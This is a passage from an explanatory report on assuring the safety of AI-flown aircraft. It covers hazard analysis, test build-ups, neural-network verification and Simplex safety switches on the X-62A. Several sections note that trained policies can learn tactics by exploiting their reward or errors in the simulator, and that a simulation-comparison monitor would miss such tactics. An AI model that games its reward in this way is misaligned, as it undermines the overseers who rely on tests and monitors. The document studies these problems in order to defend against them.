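The last step is to work out scenarios that explain why a controller would act this way, or why a correct command might have no effect. Engineers then write requirements to prevent each scenario.

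Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but the resulting list may not be, because analysts still have to think of the contexts and causes. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### The Have Leash study

In Have Leash, a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet with similar test equipment, and it would carry a safety pilot and a test engineer. Hobbs and colleagues analysed the test before anyone had built the system. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) later described a similar safety system correcting a neural network, but only in simulation.

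The team listed five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. They found six hazards that could cause them:

- The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain.
- It goes out of control.
- It leaves the permitted airspace.
- It manoeuvres violently enough to harm the pilot or the structure.
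- It loses the test data.
- It does not carry out the planned test.

The last two hazards are on the list partly because a failed test has to be reflown, which exposes the crew to the risk again. Each hazard has one matching safety constraint.

In the control diagram, the network sends its commands to a safety filter, which changes them if they would bring the aircraft too close to the lead aircraft or take it across a geofence. A selector then passes either the filtered commands or the safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. A separate monitor switches the selector to the pilot's commands if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed and load factor, or if the pilot asks for control.

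The diagram shows two weak points. The pilot's request for control goes through the monitor, so a fault there could keep the pilot from taking over. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the switch to default to the pilot when the monitor has a fault. The network, the filter and the monitor also use the same aircraft sensors, so one wrong position could cause errors in all three. The people on board can check independently by looking out of the window.

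### From a collision to a requirement

The hazard of coming too close shows how the analysis gets from a loss to a requirement:

1. **Loss:** a person dies or is injured.
2. **Hazard:** the aircraft violates the minimum separation from another aircraft or terrain.
3. **Safety constraint:** the aircraft shall keep the minimum separation.
4. **Unsafe control action:** the filter sends the selector a command that breaks this separation.
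5. **Scenario:** the filter has the wrong position for the lead or the wingman.
6. **Requirement:** the filter shall compare its inputs with their recent history and with the aircraft's physical limits. If they are unreasonable, it shall alert the safety pilot that it has failed.

For the lead and the wingman, the constraint in the third line becomes the formula

√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − ρ ≥ 0,

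where E, N and U are each aircraft's position to the east, to the north and upwards, W and L stand for wingman and lead, and ρ is the minimum separation. A computer can evaluate this many times a second.

It can also check the requirement. If the lead's reported position jumps 2,000 feet in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 20,000 feet per second, which no jet can reach. But an error that grows by 10 feet per second would probably pass, so this requirement covers only some position errors.

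The same unsafe control action has eight more scenarios, each with its own requirement. In one, the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that takes knots. A knot is about 1.69 feet per second, so the aircraft's target speed would be 69% too high. In another, the filter avoids a collision by steering through the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine, and the wingman loses control. The filter has no information about jet wash, so under the requirement the safety pilot must watch for it.

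Hobbs and colleagues give no totals, but their appendix contains 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. These counts are a poor guide to where the danger lies. Forty-two of the unsafe actions and 42 of the requirements concern messages from the lead to the wingman, mainly because the team considered each item in those messages separately and asked what would happen if it was wrong or missing. Only four unsafe actions and five requirements concern the neural network's own output. One of those five requirements is to train the network with penalties for breaking limits, with the filter switched on, or both. The analysis relies mostly on the equipment and people around the network to keep the aircraft safe.

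Many of the requirements are not yet specific enough for a machine to check. Hobbs and colleagues give no value for ρ, and they often ask for a "reasonable" tolerance or an "appropriate contingency plan". One requirement, "The wingman shall not move to a rejoin point that violates safety", is circular in the way the handbook warns about. Some of the unsafe control actions describe a bad result but not the context in which the command would produce it, which the handbook lists as a common mistake. These gaps are understandable because the team describe the requirements as early-stage research, but someone would have to fill them before a flight.

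### Hard and soft limits

The separation and the geofence are hard limits, which the filter enforces whatever the network commands. Hobbs and colleagues added four soft ones, which the network learns through penalties and the safety pilot watches in flight:

- Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman keeps its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- Within 500 feet, it stays level with the lead or below it, so that the safety pilot can see the lead.
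- Between 100 and 300 feet, it closes at less than 10 feet per second.
- It stays 50 feet away from the path that the lead has flown in the past minute, to avoid the jet wash.

These limits are soft because the risk depends on how long the aircraft breaks them. Crossing jet wash quickly may do no harm, while staying in it can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. Treating every limit as hard would also make the filter interrupt the network more often, and there might be no command that satisfied them all. Because the filter does not enforce the soft limits, the pilot has more to watch and must know that the filter leaves them out.

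Turning even these short rules into mathematics introduced errors. The published formula for the second rule requires the wingman to be below the lead, although the text also allows it to be level with the lead. The formula for the third includes the closing speed but omits the limit of 10 feet per second.

### The operating assumptions

The analysis holds only under the conditions that Hobbs and colleagues assumed for the flight:

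- The test takes place in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by sight.
- The aircraft stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which rules out hitting terrain.
- There is no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft at a safe distance. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes control.
- There are only two aircraft in the formation, and nobody is trying to interfere with them.
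- The lead flies a planned manoeuvre predictably, and the wingman is responsible for avoiding it.
- The team has planned every scenario and tried it in simulation first.
- If anything else happens, the pilots take over and end the flight.

These assumptions take the place of equipment. The filter has no function for avoiding the ground, for example, so the altitude band has to keep the aircraft clear of it. The last assumption in turn assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice when conditions are no longer as expected. That is probably the weakest assumption, because it covers everything the analysts did not think of and no instrument checks it.

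The assumption about the lead aircraft doesn't hold in a dogfight, because an opponent tries to be unpredictable. The team's method would still work, but they would have to redo much of the separation analysis.

### The Air Force's training rules

Pilots who practise dogfighting already have rules for flying close to an unpredictable opponent. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the early simulated agents had not been trained to follow these rules. Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the ACE programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the later agents' training covered a range of conditions and "mission rules of engagement".

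The public text of the training rules is the US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), a manual also known as AFMAN 11-214. Some of its rules reduce to a number, while others need judgement:

| Subject | Rule | Can a computer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather | Yes, if it has both positions |
| Floor | No unlimited manoeuvring below 5,000 feet above the ground | Yes, if it has the height of the ground |
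| Dives below 5,000 feet | No steeper than 45 degrees or 1 degree per 100 feet of height, whichever is less | Yes |
| Head-on gun attacks | Stop inside 9,000 feet if more than 135 degrees from the target's tail | Yes, if it has the target's position and heading |
| Cloud | For unlimited manoeuvring, stay 2,000 feet vertically and 1 nautical mile horizontally from cloud, with a visible horizon | Partly, because someone has to estimate the distances |
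| Losing sight | An attacker who loses sight of the opponent turns away from its last known position | Only with a definition of losing sight |
| Stopping the fight | Call "knock it off" if a dangerous situation is developing or a pilot loses situational awareness | No |

Every head-on shot in the AlphaDogfight Trials broke the head-on rule by at least 6,000 feet, because the simulated gun worked only within 3,000.

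The manual sets its floor as a height above the ground, so the limit over the runway at Edwards is about 7,300 feet above sea level. Fighters may still practise below the floor under tighter restrictions, so a program would need to determine which rules applied.

Even a simple distance limit depends on the task. The 500-foot minimum applies to air-to-air manoeuvring, and a filter that enforced it in Have Leash would prevent the wingman from joining the formation. Enforcing the limit also requires accurate position data. At a closing speed of 1,640 feet per second, a position report that is a tenth of a second old puts the opponent 164 feet too far away, so the computer would have to add a margin to the minimum.

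The manual has two calls for stopping a fight. "Terminate" stops the manoeuvring of particular aircraft, for instance when one has gone below the minimum altitude without endangering anyone. "Knock it off" ends the whole exercise, and a pilot can call it for danger even if nobody has broken a limit. Knowing whether an aircraft has broken a numerical limit is therefore not enough to tell whether it is in danger.

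Engineers could replace some of the judgement with something measurable. Have Leash does this for one kind of lost awareness by requiring the wingman to raise an alert and follow a contingency plan if it stops receiving the lead's position. But a human pilot can also lose track of a fight even when the display shows perfect data, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a neural network. The manual allows "sound aircrew judgement" in situations it does not clearly define. When a policy is flying, either its designers must have anticipated those situations or a person must be watching.

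### When it is already too late

Suppose two jets are 2,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 1,640 feet per second. They are at four times the 500-foot minimum separation, above the floor and inside the test area. But by the arithmetic for the AlphaDogfight tactic, they needed to start turning away from each other at 9 g when they were about 2,150 feet apart. They will now break the 500-foot limit in about a second, whatever either of them does. Hobbs and colleagues give a slower example, in which a wingman is at the minimum distance from the lead and closing too fast to stop.

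A program that checks only the present distance will miss this. One remedy is to set an earlier limit, as the 9,000-foot rule for head-on attacks does. Under the manual, pilots must assume that the opponent hasn't seen them. If the opponent doesn't turn, a pilot turning at 4 g needs roughly 4,600 feet to pass 500 feet away. Two seconds to react and roll into the turn add about 3,300 feet, for a total of about 7,900. The manual gives no reason for choosing 9,000 feet, but by this arithmetic the margin is sensible and not especially generous.

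A fixed distance, though, is too cautious at low speed and may be too short at very high speed. It also covers only one limit at a time, and limits can conflict. A jet flying straight at a geofence at 560 miles an hour needs about 2,300 feet to turn away at 9 g and about 5,400 feet at 4 g. At 3,000 feet from the boundary, a jet with a 4 g limit is breaking neither limit but will soon have to break one.

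Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the general problem that an aircraft may be unable to stay within a given set of limits indefinitely. Like Hobbs and colleagues, they address it by enforcing a smaller set of states, from which some available manoeuvre always keeps the aircraft within its limits.

This works only if the aircraft starts inside the smaller set. Hobbs and colleagues noticed this during their analysis and added a check that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the geofence before the network takes over. If the filter later finds no safe command, it should alert the pilot, who may be able to turn harder than the filter could because the test equipment holds experimental controllers to a smaller flight envelope than the aircraft's own. The alert would not help the two jets at 2,000 feet, which would already need more than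 9 g.

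## Checks made before a policy flew

Before policies in the ACE programme fought a real aircraft, they went through what test pilots call a build-up, a series of tests in which engineers replaced something simulated with something real at each step. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists the steps as simulation in software, simulation with the real hardware, modelling with computer-generated opponents, and live flight. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that the work took months of detailed planning among dozens of organisations.

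### From software to a live opponent

In software simulation, the agent runs on ordinary computers and flies a mathematical model of the aircraft. Only this stage is practical for large numbers of fights, such as the 3,900 that Lockheed's team used to compare versions of its AlphaDogfight agent. Engineers can also start the policy in situations that nobody would set up with a real jet, such as a steep dive just above the altitude floor. These tests reveal many bad tactics, including ones that the policy learned by exploiting its reward, as long as the simulator includes what makes them bad. The AlphaDogfight simulator, for instance, could not have shown that near-misses are dangerous.

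In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers run the agent on the computer that will fly, connected to a simulated aircraft. This can expose a message in the wrong units, a software crash or a network that runs too slowly. A policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each one. A jet pulling 9 g at 560 miles an hour turns at about 20 degrees per second, so a command that takes effect a tenth of a second late can leave the nose 2 degrees off. In AlphaDogfight, the nose had to be within 1 degree of the target for the gun to score. The test also shows whether the flight computer's arithmetic changes the policy's behaviour. Pope and colleagues found such a change when they moved their agent between graphics processors. Because the aircraft is still simulated, this stage won't reveal errors in the aerodynamic model.

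The next step is to fly the real aircraft against a simulated opponent. ACE reached this step in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own programme for longer-range combat. Each flight covered many test points, which are manoeuvres or conditions planned to yield particular pieces of evidence. According to DARPA, the teams varied the starting conditions, the simulated opponents and the simulated weapons. The wind, the engine and the aircraft's response to its controls were now real. Because the opponent was simulated, a policy that misjudged its distance could not collide with it, but the flights could provide little evidence about how a policy copes with another jet's turbulent wake, with late or missing data about that jet's position, or with a pilot who does something the simulated opponents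 never did.

Flying against a crewed F-16, as the X-62A did in September 2023, supplies much of this, but not an enemy who is trying to stay hidden. According to Search, the X-62A's agent received data about its opponent from the opponent itself, as fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could send megabits every second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and an infrared camera can lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports later tests in which an agent used data from an operational sensor to intercept a live target 27 times over eight flights. Live flight is the most realistic test, but its main weakness as evidence is that it is repeated the least. A series of 27 intercepts is very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand fights.

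### The phase that ACE skipped

In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL described ACE's plan to move from simulation to dogfights between small "subscale" aircraft later that year. AI would then fly a full-sized jet trainer, the L-39, against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. The programme skipped the small aircraft and used the X-62A instead of the L-39. Colonel Hefron, the programme manager, said this saved "a year or more" and gave the teams feedback under real flight conditions.

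Small aircraft have the advantage that nobody is on board when one crashes. A subscale phase would also have given the teams practice in moving software from a simulator to an aircraft. The programme did have some of this experience, because APL was already doing this with its own small aircraft.

Subscale flights would have shown much less about the policies that later flew the X-62A. A policy trained on an F-16's speed, weight and turning performance can't fly a small drone well without retraining, and retraining makes it a different policy. *Search* similarly argues that conclusions from drone simulators probably wouldn't hold for high-performance aircraft, because drones differ from them in speed and manoeuvrability. Skipping subscale flights therefore looks reasonable, but only because the X-62A had its own protections against a bad policy. On an aircraft without them, the first full-sized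 flight would have been much riskier.

### Differences between simulation and flight

After the December 2022 flights, Hefron said that the teams had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". Hefron said this was expected but did not specify the differences. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme said that measuring such differences was one reason to fly, and that it was critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

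Even a small difference between the simulator and the real aircraft can matter a lot to a trained policy. In the earlier example, a jet descending at 400 feet per second needed about 830 feet to level off if it could slow its descent by 3 g. Suppose a policy learns in simulation to begin its pull-up exactly 830 feet above the floor, because staying low as long as possible wins more fights. If the real aircraft manages only 2.7 g, it needs about 920 feet and drops about 90 feet below the floor. A human pilot would normally leave a margin for this kind of error, but reinforcement learning tends to remove it because in the simulator the margin only lowers the reward.

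The F-16's design makes it harder to model. The aircraft is unstable without computer assistance, so the pilot's stick sends commands to a flight control system, which computes how to move the control surfaces. ACE's agents used the same stick, rudder and throttle inputs, so they learned to fly the airframe and the flight control system together, and the simulator had to reproduce both.

The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, and according to the Air Force Research Laboratory it was imitating an F-16 in December 2022. This probably made the move from simulation to flight easier, since engineers could program the jet to respond more like the model on which the policies had trained. A good match between simulation and flight on the X-62A is therefore weaker evidence of how the same policy would handle a standard F-16.

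### What survives retraining

Once a policy was working on the jet, the teams could change it quickly. Hatch (2023), in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, reports that they flew updated agents in as little as 14 hours. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers retraining the AI daily, updating flight control laws overnight and reprogramming the aircraft to fly the next morning. Preparing a new agent took far longer. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed six months to prepare a new type of network for live flight, which was fast, according to Search, because training for ACE could take years.

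More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight. This average is a poor measure of how much the policies themselves changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing a line of code.

Such frequent changes make the flight record much weaker evidence about any one policy. Suppose the aircraft had stayed within its limits on all 21 flights. If the same policy had flown every time, the formula for a clean record would give 95% confidence that it breaks a limit on fewer than about 13% of flights. If a different policy had flown each time, the formula would give 95% confidence only that each policy breaks a limit on fewer than 95% of flights.

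When engineers change conventional software, they can trace which functions the change affects and repeat the tests for those. They can't do this with a retrained network because they can't trace a behavior, such as following the 5,000-foot rule, to particular weights. Training that improves a policy's aim might also change what it does near the floor, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights.

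Earlier tests of the flight computer, the data links and the safety system still count if those parts have not changed. Engineers can also repeat the simulated tests overnight. In real time, one computer can run 168 five-minute fights in 14 hours, and a thousand computers can run 168,000. If the policy never goes below the altitude floor in those 168,000 fights, engineers can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about one fight in 56,000. That figure applies only to the simulator. Repeating the flights takes much longer, but flying is the only way to find out where the simulator is wrong for the new policy.

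A more promising argument is that the tests really measure the training method, so if a method keeps producing policies with similar records, the next one will probably do about as well. For example, the versions of Lockheed's agent whose selectors trained with an altitude penalty dropped below the minimum altitude in fewer than 1% of their fights. The argument is fair for small updates but gets weaker as the changes grow, and the ACE teams were retraining their policies because they wanted them to fly differently.

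The Air Force could accept such short-lived evidence because it did not rely on the policy for safety. The X-62A has safety trips that switch off an agent when it approaches a limit. An official from the laboratory's programme said these trips let the team update agents and fly them again within hours.

### Have Remy

Have Remy, a project to train an AI to evade missiles, went through most of these stages in a single campaign. Students at the Test Pilot School worked on it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Most of the public information comes from Lockheed Martin, so its performance claims need some caution.

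The flights took place in late 2025. Defense One (2026) reports that the X-62A received a simulated warning of an approaching surface-to-air missile, and the AI flew an evasive manoeuvre without pilot control. OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, said the aircraft responded "in a tactically appropriate way".

According to Lockheed's account, quoted in The Aviationist, the students first defined a scenario that required split-second decisions and manoeuvres at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope. The agent then trained on "billions of simulated missions" in Supermassive, the company's simulation engine, and Lockheed says the students shaped this training in hours. If a mission lasts 30 seconds, a billion of them equal about 950 years of flying. To finish them in ten hours, the engine would have to simulate more than 800,000 seconds of flight every second.

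Many processors working in parallel could do that, but probably with fairly simple models of the aircraft and the missile. This would explain why the students next tried the agent in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator before it flew. A policy can learn to exploit an error in a simple model, such as one that allows a turn the real aircraft could not sustain, and a more detailed simulator has a good chance of exposing the error.

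None of the stages could check the missile in the same way, because it was a computer model even in the flight tests. If the simulated missile turned too slowly or lost its target too easily, the agent could have learned a manoeuvre that works only against the model, and that manoeuvre would still have succeeded in the flights. Lockheed's description of the scenario is about manoeuvring, but real evasion also involves decoys and jamming, as The Aviationist notes.

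Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 flight test points and says that they demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". That is a count of tests, not a success rate. Even if the aircraft had behaved as simulated in 100 out of 100, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its behaviour differs from the simulation less than about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes that the same agent flew every test. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the team alternated between flying and retraining or went through the steps once. Lockheed describes this work under the heading "Fly-Fix-Fly" and says that its engineers recreated the agent's real behaviour in simulation, then wrote, debugged and tested updates within hours. This suggests that they alternated, in which case the test points are divided among several versions of the agent.

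Recreating a flight in the simulator lets engineers look for the cause of a problem without flying again. But if they adjust the simulator until it reproduces the manoeuvres already flown, its agreement with those flights doesn't show that it can predict new ones. A better check is to predict the next flight with the adjusted simulator before it happens, then compare the two.

The project also included algorithms that monitored the agent. Lockheed says that they "characterize AI agents' replication of simulated performance in the real-world", but does not explain how they work. The simplest version would run the same situation in the simulator and calculate

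e(t) = |x_flight(t) − x_sim(t)|,

where x is the aircraft's state, such as its height, speed and attitude. A growing e(t) means that the aircraft is no longer doing what the simulation predicted, so the simulated test results may not apply. This could warn a pilot well before the aircraft reaches a limit. It would not detect a bad tactic that the agent had already used in simulation, because an agent that repeats its simulated mistake exactly has an e(t) of zero. The students gave feedback on these algorithms, so the monitors were themselves under evaluation, and Lockheed's statement that agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time" goes further than the published evidence.

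The company has since used Supermassive for the agent that intercepted live targets. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) repeats Lockheed's claim that full integration and ground testing took three months.

### Proving what a network will output

All of these checks test a policy in a limited number of situations, while a proof also covers situations no tester would think of. The basic method of proof is to calculate bounds on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

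Suppose a tiny network controls a jet near the 5,000-foot floor. Its input x is the rate of descent, scaled so that 0 is level flight and 1 is a dive at 400 feet per second. Its output y is the stick command, and a positive y pulls the nose up. The network has two inner units, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b + 0.25

The engineers want to prove that the policy never pushes the nose down here, so y must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Over that range, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y can't be lower than 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. This bound is too low to prove the claim, but it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which never occur at the same x.

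Splitting the range of x at 0.5 solves the problem. When x is at most 0.5, b is zero and y = x + 0.25. When x is above 0.5, y = x − (2x − 1) + 0.25 = 1.25 − x. Neither of these straight lines falls below 0.25 on its half of the range. This proves the property for every possible x, whereas testing could cover only some values.

Many neural networks use ReLUs, which are units of the form max(0, …). Each is either off or on, so n units whose state is uncertain can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. The best tools avoid checking them all by calculating tighter bounds that account for how the units depend on one another, and by splitting a case only when its bounds are inconclusive.

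Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Each question gives a tool a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 groups of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools on 30 groups. A tool called α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

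Verification has become much faster for the 45 neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises an aircraft which way to turn. When researchers first posed questions about these networks, the answers took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved the property being checked in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

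The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, far more than any policy described in the AlphaDogfight papers. But the difficulty also depends on the range of inputs to be checked. Tests of image networks typically check whether the answer stays the same when each pixel of one picture changes very slightly. A useful safety property for a flight policy would have to cover a wide range of speeds, heights and opponents. Over a wider range, more of the network's units can be either on or off, so the tool has to split the problem into more cases.

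The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers off. If an output is very close to the limit, a network that is safe in exact arithmetic may not be safe on a particular processor.

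### Proving what the aircraft will do

Proving that y is never negative would not show that the jet stays above 5,000 feet. A policy that always pulls up, but too gently, could meet this condition and still let the jet descend below that altitude. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, using reachability analysis.

The aircraft's state at step k is xₖ, and its next state is

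xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ),

where f is the mathematical model of the aircraft, π is the policy and wₖ is a disturbance, such as a gust or something the opponent does. The analysis starts with R₀, the set of all permitted starting states. It then calculates a set R₁ that contains every state the aircraft could reach after one step, a set R₂ for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets includes a state below 5,000 feet, and the analysis also covers the moments between steps, the policy is safe in the model for as long as the calculation runs.

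The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the tools enclose them in simpler, slightly larger ones. The errors build up because each set is the starting point for the next. If the error widens the enclosure by 1% at every step, the enclosure is about 2.7 times as wide as the exact set after 100 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. By then it may include states below the floor that the aircraft could never reach, in which case the check is inconclusive.

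Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to twelve problems of this kind. No network had more than a thousand units or five inner layers. The tools handled many of the problems well, including one in which a car has to keep its distance when the car in front brakes. For a simplified aeroplane, they showed that the controller breaks its limits, in one case after seven control steps, or 0.7 seconds. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster.

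The hardest problem was verifying a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that docks one spacecraft with another. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached the other. Simulated runs looked stable, but no tool could prove that the policy always obeys the limit. One reason is that the spacecraft can start just below the limit. At the closest starting position, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may start at up to 0.396, so even a slight overestimate of its speed would exceed the limit. One tool found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities in each direction.

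A good dogfighting policy would have the same problem, because it flies near its limits on purpose. It also issues commands very often. One of the twelve problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart, lasts ten seconds at 50 control steps a second, or 500 steps. One tool solved it only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. An AlphaDogfight match at the same rate could last 15,000 steps.

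| Controller | Units in inner layers | Property | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | Ten rules about the network's advice | All 186 questions settled |
| Small four-rotor drone | 192 | Reaches a set height and stays there, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it and a third could not |
| Docking spacecraft | 512 | Obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds | No proof for the full set of starts |
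| Each of Lockheed's AlphaDogfight policies | 12,288 | None published | No proof published |

Lockheed's policies each had a single inner layer with 12,288 units, more than twelve times as many as in the largest network that Sasaki and colleagues analysed with a vehicle. With 30 inputs and four outputs, such a network would have about 430,000 parameters, which is modest by the standards of the other competition. If the units are ReLUs, though, they could divide the 30-dimensional input space into as many as 10⁹⁰ regions, each with its own linear formula. A proof could still be possible, because a verification tool can handle huge numbers of regions at once when its bounds are tight. But the range of inputs the proof must cover matters more than the number of parameters.

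The opponent makes verification even harder. None of the twelve problems includes another vehicle that reacts to the controller. In a dogfight, wₖ has to cover everything the other pilot might do, and after a few seconds the other jet could be almost anywhere nearby. It may be impossible to prove that the policy stays 500 feet from all of those positions, because a determined opponent can sometimes force the aircraft together whatever the policy does.

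No public account of the AlphaDogfight Trials, the ACE flights or Have Remy reports a proof of either kind. In a statement about the ACE flights quoted by Flying, DARPA refers to new methods to "train and test" agents for compliance with safety requirements. A team may have kept a proof private, but nothing published depends on one.

Narrower proofs were probably possible. Engineers could have tried to prove, for example, that a policy never pushes the nose down in a steep dive just above the floor when the opponent is within a small region. They could also have trained the policy to make proofs easier. One of the twelve problems involves a robot steering around an obstacle and includes two networks, one trained in the usual way and one trained on whole sets of states. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the first network and just over two seconds to verify the second.

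Proofs of this kind would suit a programme that retrains every night. Each new policy would need a new proof, but a computer can attempt one without a pilot or an aircraft. If all 186 questions about ACAS Xu ran to their time limits, they would take six hours, which would fit into the 14 hours between one version of an agent and the next. The proof would still describe the modelled aircraft, so the differences that Hefron's teams found in flight would affect it as much as they affected the simulations.

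## Safety trips that switch the policy off

The ACE teams could fly policies that nobody had proved safe, because the X-62A switches off an experimental controller when the aircraft nears a limit. This is the switching form of run-time assurance, unlike a safety filter, which alters a dangerous command and leaves the controller running.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from industrial computing. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to upgrade the software in working control systems without having to trust the new version. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of their design, which became known as Simplex. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but may misbehave, with a simple one that performs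 less well but that engineers trust. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the result as having the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

Sorting a list is the easiest example. A fast new sorting program may have bugs, so a checker inspects its output. If the list is out of order or an item is missing, the system discards the output and runs a slow program that has been proved correct, so the final list is right whatever the new program does.

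Flying is harder because nobody can throw away a command that has already moved the aircraft. The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still recover. Let S be the set of states in which the aircraft is within its limits, and let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller, once engaged, keeps the aircraft in S for good. The rule is then:

*At each check, switch if the complex controller could take the aircraft out of R before the next check.*

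An aircraft that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves S. At each check, either the aircraft will still be in R at the next one whatever the complex controller does, or the trusted controller takes over while the aircraft is in R. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a buggy program or a person. Engineers do need to know R and the worst that could happen between two checks. R is usually smaller than the set of states from which some manoeuvre could save the aircraft, because the trusted controller may have only one manoeuvre.

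An obvious alternative is to build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's reply, which is that spreading effort over several versions can make a system more or less reliable. The exponential formula in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, shows why. It gives the probability that a program works throughout a mission as

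R(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate and t the length of the mission. (This R is a probability, not the set above.) Suppose the failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on a program. Three teams with a third of the budget each will then write programs that fail three times as often. If the failures are independent and the majority wins, voting raises the reliability from 99.0% to 99.7% when λt is 0.01, but lowers it from 90.5% to 83.3% when λt is 0.1. Policies that trained in the same simulator probably wouldn't fail independently either, since they could all have learned from the same error. Sha's advice was to put the effort into a small core that keeps the critical functions working.

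### The X-62A's two sets of controls

The X-62A had this structure long before anyone put a neural network in it. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes the aircraft as having a second flight control system that ran in parallel with the normal F-16 one. Once the crew engaged it in the air, the second system had almost full control of the tail, ailerons, rudder, flaps and thrust. The pilot in the front seat flew through this system, which made the aircraft respond like whatever aircraft the engineers had programmed. A safety pilot in the back seat could take over at any time.

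In the 1990s, the Air Force and its contractors used the jet to test the control laws of the F-22 fighter, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Researchers later planned to use it to test an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself in flight to compensate for damage or unexpected aerodynamics. According to the University of Illinois' *Upcoming F-16 testing featured in Aviation Week*, if there was a problem, the aircraft would lock out the controller and return control to the safety pilot.

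The upgrade before the ACE flights added the equipment for AI. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) names the new parts, which work with the older ones roughly as follows:

- The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation connects an agent to the aircraft. It includes a mission computer and tablet displays in both cockpits.
- The Model Following Algorithm makes the aircraft respond like a different one.
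- The VISTA Simulation System, built by the research company Calspan, hosts the experimental controls and carries out their commands.
- The original F-16 flight control computer keeps running alongside all of this.

A separate monitor checks the aircraft against its limits. Calspan's 2005 brochure *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* calls it the VISTA Integrity Monitor and describes it as quadruple-redundant. Hobbs and colleagues list airspeed, load factor, roll rate, sideslip and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) among the quantities such a monitor may track. It may also track how far and how fast the control surfaces move, because a surface that moves too quickly can overload the structure before the aircraft's speed or attitude has changed much.

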